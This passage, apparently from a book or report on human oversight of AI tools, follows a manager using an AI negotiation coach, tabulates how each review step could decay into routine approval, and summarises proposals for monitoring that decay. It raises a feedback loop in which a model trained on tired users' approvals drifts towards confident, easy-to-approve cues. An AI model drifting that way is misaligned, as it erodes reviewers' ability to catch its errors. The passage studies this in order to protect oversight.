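For the first 15 minutes the coach stays off. The manager knows from a colleague in production that the company may drop the product that uses these brackets after one year. Accepting the minimum would save €60,000 a year, but if the product ended, the company would have to buy 20,000 useless brackets for €2.28 million. If *p* is the chance of that happening, the expected gain in euros over two years is

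120,000(1 − *p*) + (60,000 − 2,280,000)*p* = 120,000 − 2,340,000*p*

This is positive only if *p* is below about 5 percent, and the manager thinks *p* is nearer 20 percent. In the last five minutes, the manager turns on the coach, which suggests a one-year minimum. The manager hadn't thought of this, and it avoids the risk.

After the break, the manager proposes €115 with a one-year minimum and four weeks' delivery, and the supplier agrees. The manager checks the terms against the written list before accepting. That afternoon a colleague with no stake in the deal reads the log, looks for the same transcription error in other calls, and releases the order.

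| Step | Contributions that survive | How it could become routine approval |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing without the coach | Independent judgement, information the AI lacks | The manager copies last year's target or asks the AI for one |
| Repeating "Offer 110" | Power to refuse, human speed | The company automates more decisions each time nothing goes wrong |
| Questioning "Offer 120" | Time to refuse, understanding of the cue, information the AI lacks | After months of accurate transcripts, the manager stops comparing them with what they hear |
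| Adjourning | Time to refuse, independent judgement, information the AI lacks | The manager avoids breaks to keep calls short, or spends them consulting the coach |
| Accepting the deal | Power to refuse, answerability | The manager ticks off the list without reading it |
| Reviewing the log | Suitable intentions, answerability | The colleague releases the day's orders in one batch |

Mitchell and colleagues suggest detecting this decay by watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They would respond to missed seeded cues with a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that an employer could misuse the data to judge performance. They also warn of a feedback loop in which a vendor trains its next model on accepted suggestions, and approvals from tired users push it towards confident cues that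 are easy to approve without thought. A company can reduce that risk by forbidding the vendor to train on its staff's approvals unless someone has checked them.
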